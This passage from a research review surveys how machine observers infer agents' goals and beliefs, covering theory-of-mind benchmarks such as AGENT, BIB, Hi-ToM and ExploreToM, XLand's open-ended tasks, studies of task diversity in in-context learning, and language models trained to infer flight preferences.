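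These failures probably have different causes. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the training tasks include no inefficient agents. An ideal observer fitted to those tasks would have no reason to expect an agent to keep taking detours, so the video network's 50.1% on that task is what one would expect from a fitted prior. The preference task is different because agents in the training data have stable preferences and walk efficiently. An observer that learned this and applied it to the new room would get nearly every pair right, so a score near 50% suggests a shortcut.

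Trial length may also explain the failure. Preferred objects were next to the agent in training but far away in the evaluation, so the familiarisation trials became much longer. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the recurrent encoder may not have processed the longer sequences well. A network could fail for this reason even if it could infer preferences from short walks.

Gandhi and colleagues did not test the meta-IRL methods of Xu and colleagues or Yu and colleagues, because those methods require practice in the environment and BIB allows only observation. BIB's tasks come from earlier studies of infants, but they left testing infants on BIB itself to later work.

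### How much the planners knew in advance

Shu and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues both conclude that built-in planning transfers better than learned prediction, and both benchmarks seem to support this. How far it holds depends on what the designers gave each planner.

HBToM adds a layer of priors to ordinary Bayesian inverse planning. For each agent, it keeps a probability distribution over preferred objects and another over β, the reliability of the noisy planner. Its prior favours neither object. If an agent chooses the blue object over the red one in all eight familiarisation trials, the probability that it will choose blue again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. For a new agent, the probability of choosing blue is still 50%. The networks missed this distinction between agents.

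The model learns about efficiency in a similar way. It considers five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8. A step directly away from the goal adds two steps to the journey. An agent with β = 0.8 is therefore about five times as likely to step towards the goal as away from it, while an agent with β = 0.2 is only 1.5 times as likely. After eight walks full of detours, the model puts most of the probability on the low values, so another detour is no longer surprising.

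Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the rules of the grid into HBToM by hand, including the penalty for each move and the fact that the key removes the barrier. They also added a rule that agents ignore objects they cannot reach. HBToM read the positions and identities of the agents directly from data files, whereas the video network received images and had to learn from 4,000 episodes what a key does.

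HBToM did not use BIB's training episodes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned a small classifier to turn its probabilities into a rating of surprise, using 220 synthetic episodes that resembled the evaluation episodes and included implausible behaviour. The networks learned only from plausible behaviour. The classifier has six adjustable numbers, so this tuning can't explain much of the gap. But HBToM's designers knew the target generator when they built the model, so its score is more like the ceiling for training on B than a transfer score.

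BIPaCK is a fairer test because it has less information about the simulator that produced the animations, and so does not simply run that simulator backwards. It uses a different physics engine, replaces all obstacles with boxes and all agents and objects with spheres, and has to estimate gravity, friction and effort costs from the training videos. Its planner also differs from the program that moved the agents, which used hand-written waypoints and actions such as jumping and climbing.

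BIPaCK was, however, given the most important assumption about behaviour, that agents want objects and weigh their rewards against the effort of getting them. This assumption holds in all four scenarios, including those that were new to ToMnet-G, so BIPaCK always faced the same kind of agent. Its accuracy fell most, from 85% to 75%, in efficiency trials with a smaller obstacle when it had not trained on that scenario. These trials depended on effort costs that it had to learn, and an inaccurate estimate led it to predict that the agent would walk round a wall when the agent actually jumped over it.

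The benchmarks therefore show that a planner with the right behaviour model can transfer to new scenes, but not that it can transfer to unfamiliar behaviour. Transfer to new scenes is useful but unsurprising, because a planner recalculates the best path for every layout. If an agent jumped for fun, for instance, BIPaCK would infer a wall behind the screen. BIB's inefficient agents are new to the networks but not to HBToM, which already had a parameter for them. When Shah and colleagues gave an exact planner the wrong behaviour model, it did no better than a network with the same assumption.

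Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that such models take more design work, and that this work grows as environments become more realistic and goals more complex. This matters for a household assistant because its designers could not list every object and goal in advance.

### Goals written as programs

A large pretrained model can supply possible goals that the designers did not list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) combines such a model with a planner to infer a person's intention from one to three demonstrations. It represents an intention as a short Python program that takes a scene description and returns goals and constraints for that scene. For example, a program for putting utensils in a pot in order of size finds the utensils in any kitchen and sorts them before it calls the planner. The method uses Bayes' theorem to infer programs, as Bayesian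 IRL does to infer reward functions.

There are infinitely many programs, so the system can't score them all. Instead, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, proposes candidates, and the planner scores each one. The planner checks whether the demonstration achieved the program's goals. It then compares the demonstrator's plan with other plans that would have achieved them, because a detour suggests an extra goal only if a more direct route was available.

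The third part of the score favours specific explanations. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. If only 5% of the easy ways to move the mug keep it upright, the demonstration is 20 times as likely under "keep it upright and put it on the coaster" as under "put it on the coaster". The vision-language model receives the scores and information on which goals or constraints failed, then proposes better programs.

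Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 sorting tasks in a simple 2D world. One task was to move the circles to the top right if there was a triangle, and the boxes if there wasn't. The table gives the percentage of new scenes in which a planner using the inferred program did what the demonstrator intended.

| | Spatial tasks, one demonstration | Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | Tasks with conditions or counting, three demonstrations |
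|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model alone | 18.7 | 22.4 | 14.5 |
| With the planner's scores | 30.4 | 58.9 | 24.0 |

Extra demonstrations helped much more when the planner scored the programs. The vision-language model alone gained less than four points from two more demonstrations, while the full system gained 28. This would be expected if the planner lets the system use the evidence instead of relying on the model's first guess.

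They then tested the system on four long tidying tasks, which a person demonstrated by controlling a real robot arm through a virtual-reality headset. The system inferred the correct program for three of the four tasks, with either one or three demonstrations. Without the planner's scores, it inferred none. In new scenes with different objects and clutter, the planned behaviour was right 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the scores, the success rate after three demonstrations fell to 10%. Zandonati and colleagues report a smaller lead of 28 points over vision-language planning baselines, apparently because one variant did better without the reconstructed scene.

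The changes here are again to the environment. The person controlled the same arm that later carried out the task, and the planner could already pick, move and place objects. The system has no training generator of its own, and its prior over goals comes from what the vision-language model learned in training. That prior probably covers many more human goals than one written for a grid world, but nobody can write it down or use it for exact inference.

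The behaviour model also assigns zero likelihood to any program whose goals the demonstration does not satisfy. If someone tried to put a mug on a coaster and missed, the model would permanently rule out their true intention.

### Transfer between datasets of stories

Research on language models provides many more cross-generator tests because it has many datasets of stories about who knows what. Most questions resemble the Sally–Anne test and ask where a character thinks an object is. These tests measure inference about beliefs, not rewards, but they show how observers perform when the generator changes.

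Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, came close to running the full matrix. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on every combination of three datasets. Hi-ToM has template stories in which characters enter rooms, leave and move objects, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories from a program designed to find difficult cases. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer, on 900 examples from each dataset.

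They also tested the models on OpenToM, a dataset of stories written by a language model, and on FANToM questions that ask for a list of characters instead of a choice between two answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the training sets.

| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
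| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Training on a dataset raised accuracy on that dataset by 28 to 65 points. When the model was trained on only one dataset, its accuracy on the other two training datasets always fell below the untrained model's. Accuracy on OpenToM stayed within three points of 59.2% for all seven training combinations. The diagonal scores show how well the model can do on each of the three training datasets, so the poor transfer between them isn't due to questions it couldn't learn to answer. Part of the improvement on FANToM may be superficial. The untrained model scored 27% on two-choice questions, which is worse than guessing, so training may partly have reversed a consistent error.

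In Hi-ToM, a first-order question asks where Anne thinks the apple is, and a fourth-order question asks where Anne thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks it is. The untrained model scored 66% on first-order questions and 34% on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73% and 94%, although it had never trained on fourth-order questions. A model that tracked beliefs should be less accurate on more deeply nested questions. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had instead learned a pattern in the templates that becomes more reliable as the questions get deeper. Training only on fourth-order questions reduced first-order accuracy to 35%.

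Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) obtained much better transfer with their own generator in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*. Their program tracks what each character knows after every action, so it can work out the correct answers without a language model. It searches for sequences of actions that lead a language model to answer questions wrongly, and a language model then rewrites the sequences as natural prose. Sclar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 79,700 questions with answers, using both the bare sequences and the prose versions, and tested it on five other datasets.

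| Dataset | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1 score) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The gains are largest where the test stories most resemble the training stories. ToMi's characters can only enter, leave and move objects between containers, and ExploreToM includes all three actions. Hi-ToM, ToMi's successor, adds a form of communication. Sclar and colleagues call their stories a conceptual superset of earlier work. The training generator could therefore probably produce stories like ToMi's, and a fitted prior could explain the improvement. Scores improved less on BigToM and OpenToM, which use language models to write their stories. Scores on FANToM did not improve, but its conversations can run to over 1,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and the training examples had at most 300,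 so length may be the reason, as with the long walks in BIB.

The two studies got opposite results when they trained models on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM. Accuracy fell by 7 points for Sarangi and Salam and rose by 29 for Sclar and colleagues. Sclar and colleagues used nearly 90 times as many examples, a different model and ordinary supervised training. They also included the bare sequences of actions, which look more like Hi-ToM's templates. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, so the failure Sarangi and Salam reported may apply only to small training sets or to their training method.

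Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, show that even successful transfer need not involve reasoning about minds. They trained small Qwen models on 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and a Hi-ToM-style generator, then tested them on ToMi. Reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 48% to 80%. Supervised training on the answers alone also raised it to 80%.

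Reinforcement learning also made the smaller models' reasoning collapse. One with 1.5 billion parameters wrote responses 88% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%. Models with 7 billion parameters kept writing out who knew what. The reasoning of one of them also helped GPT-4o-mini answer fourth-order questions, even after Lu and colleagues removed the concluding sentence. Model size therefore seems to affect whether training produces explicit reasoning, but this difference could not be seen from the accuracy scores alone.

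Transfer from Hi-ToM to ToMi is weak evidence of a general skill, because a shortcut learned on one generator can also work on another if both share the regularity the shortcut relies on.

Sclar and colleagues also found a problem that applies to any generator. When they combined ToMi's actions at random, all the characters had the same beliefs in at least 78% of the stories, so answering the questions didn't require reasoning about different minds. Accuracy on ToMi depended on training with enough stories in which the characters' beliefs differed. A program that places objects and agents at random could similarly produce many scenes in which the agent's preferred object is also the nearest, so an observer can predict where the agent will walk without inferring a preference.

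### The comparisons still missing

The table shows what each study changed and which comparisons it included.

| Study | What changed at test | Ceiling from training on the target | Exact inference with the training prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Scenes and the inferences they require | Yes | Approximated by BIPaCK |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Layouts, combinations of lessons, some inefficient agents | No | No; HBToM later used a different prior |
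| Zandonati and colleagues | Objects and layouts | No | No |
| Sarangi and Salam | Stories and types of question | For three of the five test sets | No |
| Sclar and colleagues | Stories | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Stories, with similar plots | No | No |

None of these studies runs the full matrix of tests for reward inference. AGENT and BIB measure surprise, the story datasets mostly concern beliefs, and the robot study tests goal inference but has no training generator. The studies also vary the environment or story style far more often than the agents' behaviour, although a wrong behaviour model is the more dangerous error.

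The full matrix should be feasible in small grids. Researchers could train a reward-inference network on agents that plan only a short way ahead, then test it on agents that are overconfident. A second network, trained on the overconfident agents, would give the ceiling. Exact inference that assumes short-sighted planning would give the baseline, if there were few enough possible rewards to enumerate. Each test agent should also demonstrate a few known goals, so that the network may be able to distinguish an unfamiliar bias from an unfamiliar goal.

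## Open-ended environments and the effect of task variety

The networks that failed on AGENT and BIB had trained on only a few kinds of scene, so a generator that produces far more varied scenes might help. The largest experiments with varied tasks come from reinforcement learning, where researchers have trained agents on pools of up to 25 billion tasks. Most of these agents pursue their own goals without inferring those of others. Smaller studies of prediction tasks measure more directly how much variety a network needs to handle tasks it has not trained on.

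### Building goals from predicates

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes XLand, a 3D game world built at DeepMind. Players walk around, carry coloured objects and compete or cooperate. A program builds their goals from predicates, which are statements about the world that are true or false at any moment. The program applies four basic relations (near, on, seeing and holding) to objects, players and floors, and can negate any of these relations.

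A goal is a list of options, and each option is a list of predicates that must all be true at once. The player gets a reward of 1 for every time step in which at least one option is satisfied:

$$r(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s),$$

where $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if predicate j of option i is true in state s, and 0 otherwise. One example in the paper has two options:

- hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)
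- near(me, yellow sphere) and see(me, opponent) and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere)

A player that stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere gets nothing from the first option. It gets a reward from the second as long as it can see the opponent and the opponent isn't holding the yellow sphere. The goal has four different predicates, so there are 16 combinations of true and false, five of which give a reward.

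With about 200 predicates, and three options of three predicates each, the program can generate more than 10^18 goals. There are more than 10^37 two-player games, and a floor plan of nine by nine tiles has more than 10^16 layouts. These figures overstate the variety that matters for reward inference. Every XLand goal depends only on the current state, so no player wants to visit two places in a fixed order. Every satisfied goal also gives a reward of exactly 1, so a player that wants to hold a purple or a yellow sphere never prefers one to the other. The AGENT benchmark tests the trade-off between a preferred object and a long walk. In XLand, this trade-off arises only because a longer walk leaves less time to collect rewards.

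### How a curriculum selects tasks

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn from. Stooke and colleagues therefore tested each candidate task before training on it, with ten runs by the agent and ten by a control player that acted at random. They kept the task if the agent rarely scored highly but reliably beat the control, and the control scored poorly. For example, the thresholds could require the agent to beat the control by more than 2 points in all ten runs and never score above 450 out of 900. These thresholds changed during training. Several agents trained in parallel, and when one was better than another on every measure, a copy of the better agent, with slightly altered thresholds, replaced the worse one.

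The final agent scored some reward in 95% of the held-out test tasks. Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible for people too, such as making an opponent pick up an object. The agent also scored on hand-written versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, neither of which was in its training data. When the researchers removed task selection from a later stage of training, the agent's score on its weaker tasks (the tenth percentile) fell by about 65%.

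A curriculum also changes the distribution of the training data, which matters if the learner is an observer. In the earlier room, where one agent in five always takes the nearest object, an ideal observer assigns an 83% probability that an agent that takes the nearby green object prefers green. Suppose a curriculum replays the surprising cases, in which the agent turned out to prefer orange, five times as often as the others. The two preferences then appear equally often among these cases in the training data, and the ideal answer becomes 50%. The observer would learn the curriculum's prior instead of the generator's, and would be wrong even about agents drawn directly from the generator.

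### More tasks and larger networks

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) extended XLand with production rules. These rules replace objects with new ones when the objects meet a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube. A task can hide some or all of its rules, so the player has to experiment. Their agent, AdA, attempts the same task several times and remembers its earlier attempts, but its weights stay fixed.

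Extra attempts improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the training distribution. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. In one task that people could solve and AdA could not, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another. This simple skill is extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had almost no training on it despite a space of more than 10^40 tasks.

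Bauer and colleagues also compared a pool of 200 million tasks with one of 25 billion. Agents of the same size did better with the larger pool, and the difference was greater for the larger of the two networks tested. The larger pool had more than ten times as many layouts and ten times as many games, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of variety helped. A network with 265 million Transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when both were trained from scratch, but better when both first learned to imitate a smaller trained agent.

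Few research groups can run experiments on this scale. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) therefore rebuilt the idea in *XLand-MiniGrid*, a fast grid world with millions of ready-made tasks, where simple agents can train at millions of steps per second. A grid world like this would also suit the cross-generator tests still missing for reward inference.

### Three different learning problems

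The success of these agents says little about inferring what others want, because they solve different problems.

| Problem | What the learner receives | What it has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a given goal | A description of the goal | How to achieve it | The XLand agent |
| Finding its own reward | Rewards for its own actions | Which outcomes pay | A player of two-armed bandits |
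| Inferring another's goal | Another agent's behaviour | What that agent wants | PEMIRL |

The XLand agent receives its own goal in coded form but no reward signal. AdA receives both its goal and its rewards, but may have to discover how the world works. AdA's experiments resemble those of a bandit player, but neither agent has to infer anyone's goal to be trained successfully.

The last two problems involve a different kind of evidence. An agent that picks up the green object and gets nothing knows that green is worth nothing to it. But an observer who only sees someone else walk past the green object can't tell whether that person dislikes green, didn't notice it or is saving it for later. To choose among these explanations, the observer needs a behaviour model, which an agent that experiments with its own rewards never has to learn.

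XLand's multiplayer games could in principle encourage agents to learn to infer each other's goals, since players cannot see them. However, Stooke and colleagues report that their agent tags (removes from play for three seconds) opponents holding an object relevant to its own goal, whatever they intend to do with it. In a variant of rock–paper–scissors with coloured spheres, the agent faced an opponent that always went for the yellow sphere. It learned to steal the yellow sphere but didn't deliberately pick up the purple one, which would have beaten yellow. Both behaviours require only responding to what the opponent is holding, not inferring its goal.

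### Learning from a demonstrator within an episode

Bauer and colleagues tested whether AdA could learn from a demonstration. An expert agent controlled AdA's body during the first attempt at a task, and AdA then continued alone. Although AdA had never trained on demonstrations of this kind, it scored higher with a demonstration than without one, but lower than the expert. But AdA already had a description of the goal, so the expert only showed it how to reach that goal.

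Of these systems, the agent in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) is the closest to an observer. It shares a 3D world with an expert, watches the expert from the outside, and has to use what the expert shows it. Its weights are fixed after training by reinforcement learning, so it can learn about a new task only from the current episode. It could follow the expert in many tasks it had not trained on, and it remembered what it had seen within the episode. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of related work, adds that the agent could learn a new behaviour from a single human demonstration, although it had never trained on human data.

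This is a real cross-generator result, because people move differently from programmed experts. It doesn't show that the agent infers goals, since an agent can succeed by remembering where the expert went and going there too, without knowing why the expert went there. The paper itself treats its subject as imitation. Moving a wall after the demonstration, as Yu and colleagues did in PEMIRL's maze, would distinguish inferring the goal from copying the route. The demonstrators were also experts whose knowledge was useful to the agent, so following them was a good policy, and the agent had no incentive to learn to recognize when a demonstrator is mistaken or wants something else.

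### How many tasks are enough

Measuring the effect of variety itself requires tasks for which the best possible answer is known. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used linear functions, each defined by eight weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A transformer receives up to 16 examples of inputs with noisy outputs and predicts the output for the next input. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks, trained the network only on those, and tested it on new ones.

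Exact inference here can assume either that only the M tasks on the list exist, which gives the lowest possible training loss, or that tasks follow the full Gaussian distribution that the list came from. The two assumptions can lead to very different estimates. Suppose that each task has a single weight, the list contains only the weights 1 and −1, the true weight is 0.3, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. After 16 examples with an input of 1 and an average output of 0.3, inference from the list makes a weight of 1 practically certain, while inference from a Gaussian with variance 1 gives an estimate of 0.295.

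With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if only those tasks existed, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved from the list towards the Gaussian. More training data per task brought it closer to inference from the list until the number of tasks passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Beyond that, more data brought it closer to inference from the Gaussian, even though inference from the list would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian, because the transformer outperforms the exact Bayesian answer for its training tasks.

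Among the three hypotheses, though, this result fits the fitted prior. The generator is the program that drew the list, and the network learned to match exact inference under that program's prior. When Raventós and colleagues drew the weights from a Laplace distribution instead, the network matched exact inference for that distribution. Recovering the generator's assumptions from a finite sample is valuable, but the network did not go beyond them.

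The threshold rose only moderately with the complexity of the task, and was roughly 2^14 tasks for 8 weights, 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks evenly would grow exponentially. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, presumably because it had less room to memorise the list.

### A threshold that can move

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that a single threshold does not fully describe the effect of task variety. They trained small transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains. Each chain has ten symbols, and the current symbol determines the probabilities for the next. A network can memorise the K chains and identify which one produced a sequence, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Memorising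 works with shorter sequences but fails on a new chain.

When K was below a first threshold, the network memorised. Just above it, the network first learned the general method, but after enough further training it switched to memorising and could no longer handle new chains. The general method lasted longer as K increased, and Gibson and colleagues infer a second threshold above which it would last indefinitely. They attribute the first threshold to how quickly the circuits for the two methods develop relative to each other, and the second to the number of chains the network can store. Raventós and colleagues had seen a similar reversal below their threshold, where the network approached the Gaussian answer and then moved away from it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such changes as a trade-off between how well a method fits the training data and how complicated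 it is.

A designer therefore can't rely on a fixed number of training agents for reward inference, because a larger network or a longer training run may memorise a population that a smaller network or a shorter run would generalise from. Many of the observers described earlier trained on few distinct goals, from the pedestrian observer's 15 agents to MandRIL's 1,000 or so tasks. These numbers may be sufficient, since some of the goals have only two or three dimensions, but designers should test on new goals from the same generator both early and late in training.

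### How much of the space the tasks cover

Variety also depends on how different the tasks are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, also used linear functions, but with ten weights that define a direction in space. They trained each transformer only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested it on all directions, including nearly opposite ones.

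Networks trained on angles of less than about 120° did well only inside the training region. Those trained on wider angles did about equally well everywhere. With noisy outputs, the threshold was about 135°. Exact inference with the training prior can't generalize this way, because it gives zero probability to every direction outside the region and can at best pick the nearest one inside. Networks above the threshold therefore beat this mismatched Bayesian baseline, and also came close to the optimum on their own training distribution. This is the clearest case so far of a network that meets both conditions for a transferable skill.

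These networks generalized across a smaller gap than the angles suggest, because in ten dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. A region with an angle of 120° contains about 94% of all directions, and one of 135° contains more than 99%. Still, the hardest test directions were 55° from the nearest direction in the 120° region, and networks trained on angles as small as 45° showed some ability outside their region.

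A simple method, ordinary least squares, also solves every task in the space. It recovers the weights of any linear function, whatever their direction, and the broadly trained networks performed much like it. An observer of planning agents has no such universal formula, since many rewards can lead to the same walk.

Broad training also had a drawback. With few examples, the narrowly trained networks beat least squares on tasks from their own region because their prior was strong and correct. Goddard and colleagues gave the networks 50 examples for ten unknown weights, whereas an assistant may have to act on two or three demonstrations. A broad generator makes the assistant less likely to be badly wrong about an unusual person, but the assistant will need to watch an ordinary person for longer.

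Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of tasks and the angle together, in 480 networks. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks everywhere, and those trained on many similar tasks succeeded only within the training region. Networks succeeded outside that region only when training combined many tasks with a wide angle.

### Controls with matched statistics

A network may do well on new tasks without using the structure built into them. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) tests for this by comparing tasks generated from a grammar of simple rules with control tasks that have comparable statistical complexity but lack the rules. People did better on the tasks with rules, while a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning did better on the control tasks. The network did reasonably well on new tasks of both kinds, so its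 score on the structured tasks alone would have suggested that it had learned the rules. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) extends the design to eight kinds of structure, such as symmetry, copying and tree shapes, each with a matched control.

None of the reward-inference experiments described so far includes a comparable control, although one would be easy to build. The control agents would take each object as often as the goal-directed agents do, after walks of similar length, but would have no stable goal. If an observer predicted both populations equally well, it would be relying on the statistics of the walks. The same comparison would be possible in XLand, whose goals also come from a grammar.

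### Which goal an agent carries over

Training can leave an agent's goal ambiguous. An agent that has only ever collected red crosses may go for anything red or for any cross when it has to choose. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how agents resolve such ambiguities. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each with a different training history. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times in each of 276 kinds of two-object maze and recorded which object it reached first.

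The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, on the assumption that higher-scoring objects are chosen more often. These scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even when the new goal had nothing in common with the old one.

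To predict these preferences from the training history alone, Brown and Young model an agent with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, and the increase spreads to other objects according to their similarity. From a neutral start, an object with features φ ends up with the value

$$V(\phi)=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi^{\top} S S^{\top}\phi_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2},$$

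where $\phi_g$ describes the goal, 1/τ is the level that training aims for, and the matrix S determines how strongly each feature attracts learning.

Suppose shape has a salience of 2, colour has a salience of 1, and the target level is 1. After an agent trains on a red cross, crosses of any other colour are worth 0.8 and other red objects 0.2. If the same agent then trains on a black cross, which is already worth 0.8, only 0.2 is missing, and four fifths of that goes to shape. Black ends up with a value of 0.04, compared with 0.2 if the agent had trained on the black cross first, and red keeps its 0.2. This calculation reproduces three of the effects that Brown and Young observed: old values persist, a shared feature gets stronger, and the shared feature blocks learning about new features.

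The model has 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents in the full data set, which includes agents that trained with distractor objects. It predicted preferences better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order had a small effect in this data. The agents all shared one architecture and training algorithm, and each had a single random seed.

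Unlike IRL, this approach predicts an agent's goals from its training history, without using its behaviour. The two could be combined by using the history to set a prior and the behaviour to correct it. That might help an observer of artificial agents, because their developers have a record of their training, whereas no such record exists for people.

The results also suggest a risk for observers, which could rely on either of two cues that always occur together in training. An observer's architecture may affect which cue it uses. BIB's feedforward network, which linked an agent's preference to a place instead of an object, may be an example.

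### What more rewards cannot fix

All of these studies vary what the learner has to infer but use the same rule to turn it into data. Raventós and colleagues and Goddard and colleagues always computed the output as a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The equivalent rule in reward inference is the behaviour model. If a test flipped the sign of every output, Goddard and colleagues' broadly trained networks would still predict well, because flipping the signs of the weights gives another linear function. But anyone who inferred the weights from the predictions would get the true weights with their signs flipped. Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner creates the same problem in reward inference.

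A greater variety of rewards can even make the inference worse, because the observer may then interpret a mistake as a goal. Suppose an agent wants an orange object but wrongly believes that the direct corridor is closed, so it makes a detour past a yellow sphere. An observer whose generator contains only agents that want orange or green will treat the detour as noise and correctly infer that the agent wants orange. If the generator also includes agents that want to pass the yellow sphere on their way to the orange object, the observer can get this wrong. For example, these agents might make up 10% of those that end at orange and take the detour 80% of the time, compared with 1% for the rest. The observer would then assign a 90% probability to the wrong goal after one detour and 99.9% after a second.

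More varied behaviour among the training agents reduces the error. If one in ten of the training agents that want only orange also believes that the corridor is closed, and takes the detour 80% of the time, the same observer gives the wrong goal a probability of 50% after one detour and 53% after two. It still can't distinguish between the two explanations, but it no longer assigns a high probability to the wrong one. Watching the agent in a room without a corridor could then show which explanation is right.

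The mixture bound applies here only if the generator contains agents that plan in the new way, and adding more goals will not add such agents. Training with a variety of partners can introduce different behaviour. AdA could be another source, because its early attempts at tasks with hidden rules contain genuine mistakes, and the program that set the tasks records what AdA was trying to do. However, these mistakes would all come from one network with one training history, and people also make mistakes that this network does not.

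## Language models trained on synthetic users

Most of the reward-inference networks described so far started from random weights, so everything they learned about agents came from a generator. A language model trains on a vast amount of text by and about people before it trains on synthetic users. This earlier training may help it with real people, but it also makes success harder to interpret, because the cause may be the text and not the synthetic users.

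### Inferring preferences from flight choices

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models act as a flight-booking assistant. Each conversation has five rounds. In each round, the assistant receives the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommends one. A simulated user then reveals which flight it prefers, without giving a reason.

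The user's reward function is a list of four hidden weights, one per feature. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights. The features run from 0 to 1, and the user always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the user with no preferences leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

The task comes from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), in which people received eight hidden weights and wrote requests such as "one stop that is short". Their wording was evidence about both the weights and the flight they wanted. Qiu and colleagues removed the requests, which leaves an ordinary IRL problem with one action per round.

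Because these users never make mistakes, a Bayesian update only has to cross out the users who would have chosen differently. A smaller version with two features, duration and price, has 24 possible users. Suppose that the first two rounds offer these flights:

| Round | Flight | Duration | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | B | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | C | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | D | 0.4 | 0.2 |
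| 2 | E | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | F | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The user picks A. If d and p are the weights for duration and price, A beats B when p > 1.5d and beats C when p < −3d. Nine of the 24 users meet both conditions, and with a uniform prior, each of the nine now has a probability of 1/9. All nine prefer short flights, with an average duration weight of −0.78. They disagree about price, and their average price weight is only 0.11.

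An assistant that plans with these averages assigns values of −0.29 to D, −0.17 to E and −0.61 to F, so it recommends E. This was the best guess at the time, since six of the nine remaining users would have chosen E, but the user picks D. The three users who would pick D have an average weight for price of −0.67, so the assistant now infers that the user likes cheap flights.

Two of the last three users have weights of (−1, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5). Doubling every weight changes none of a user's choices, so no further evidence can distinguish these two. In the full task, 80 users have a counterpart who makes the same choices for this reason.

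Qiu and colleagues tested each assistant on 100 new sets of flights after every round. The exact Bayesian assistant chose the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing. After five rounds, the small open models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 37% or 38%, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51%. People who played the assistant for a subset of the users scored 47%. Most of the models hardly improved after the first round, and giving Gemma 30 rounds instead of five made little difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would benefit from the training described next.

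### True answers and educated guesses

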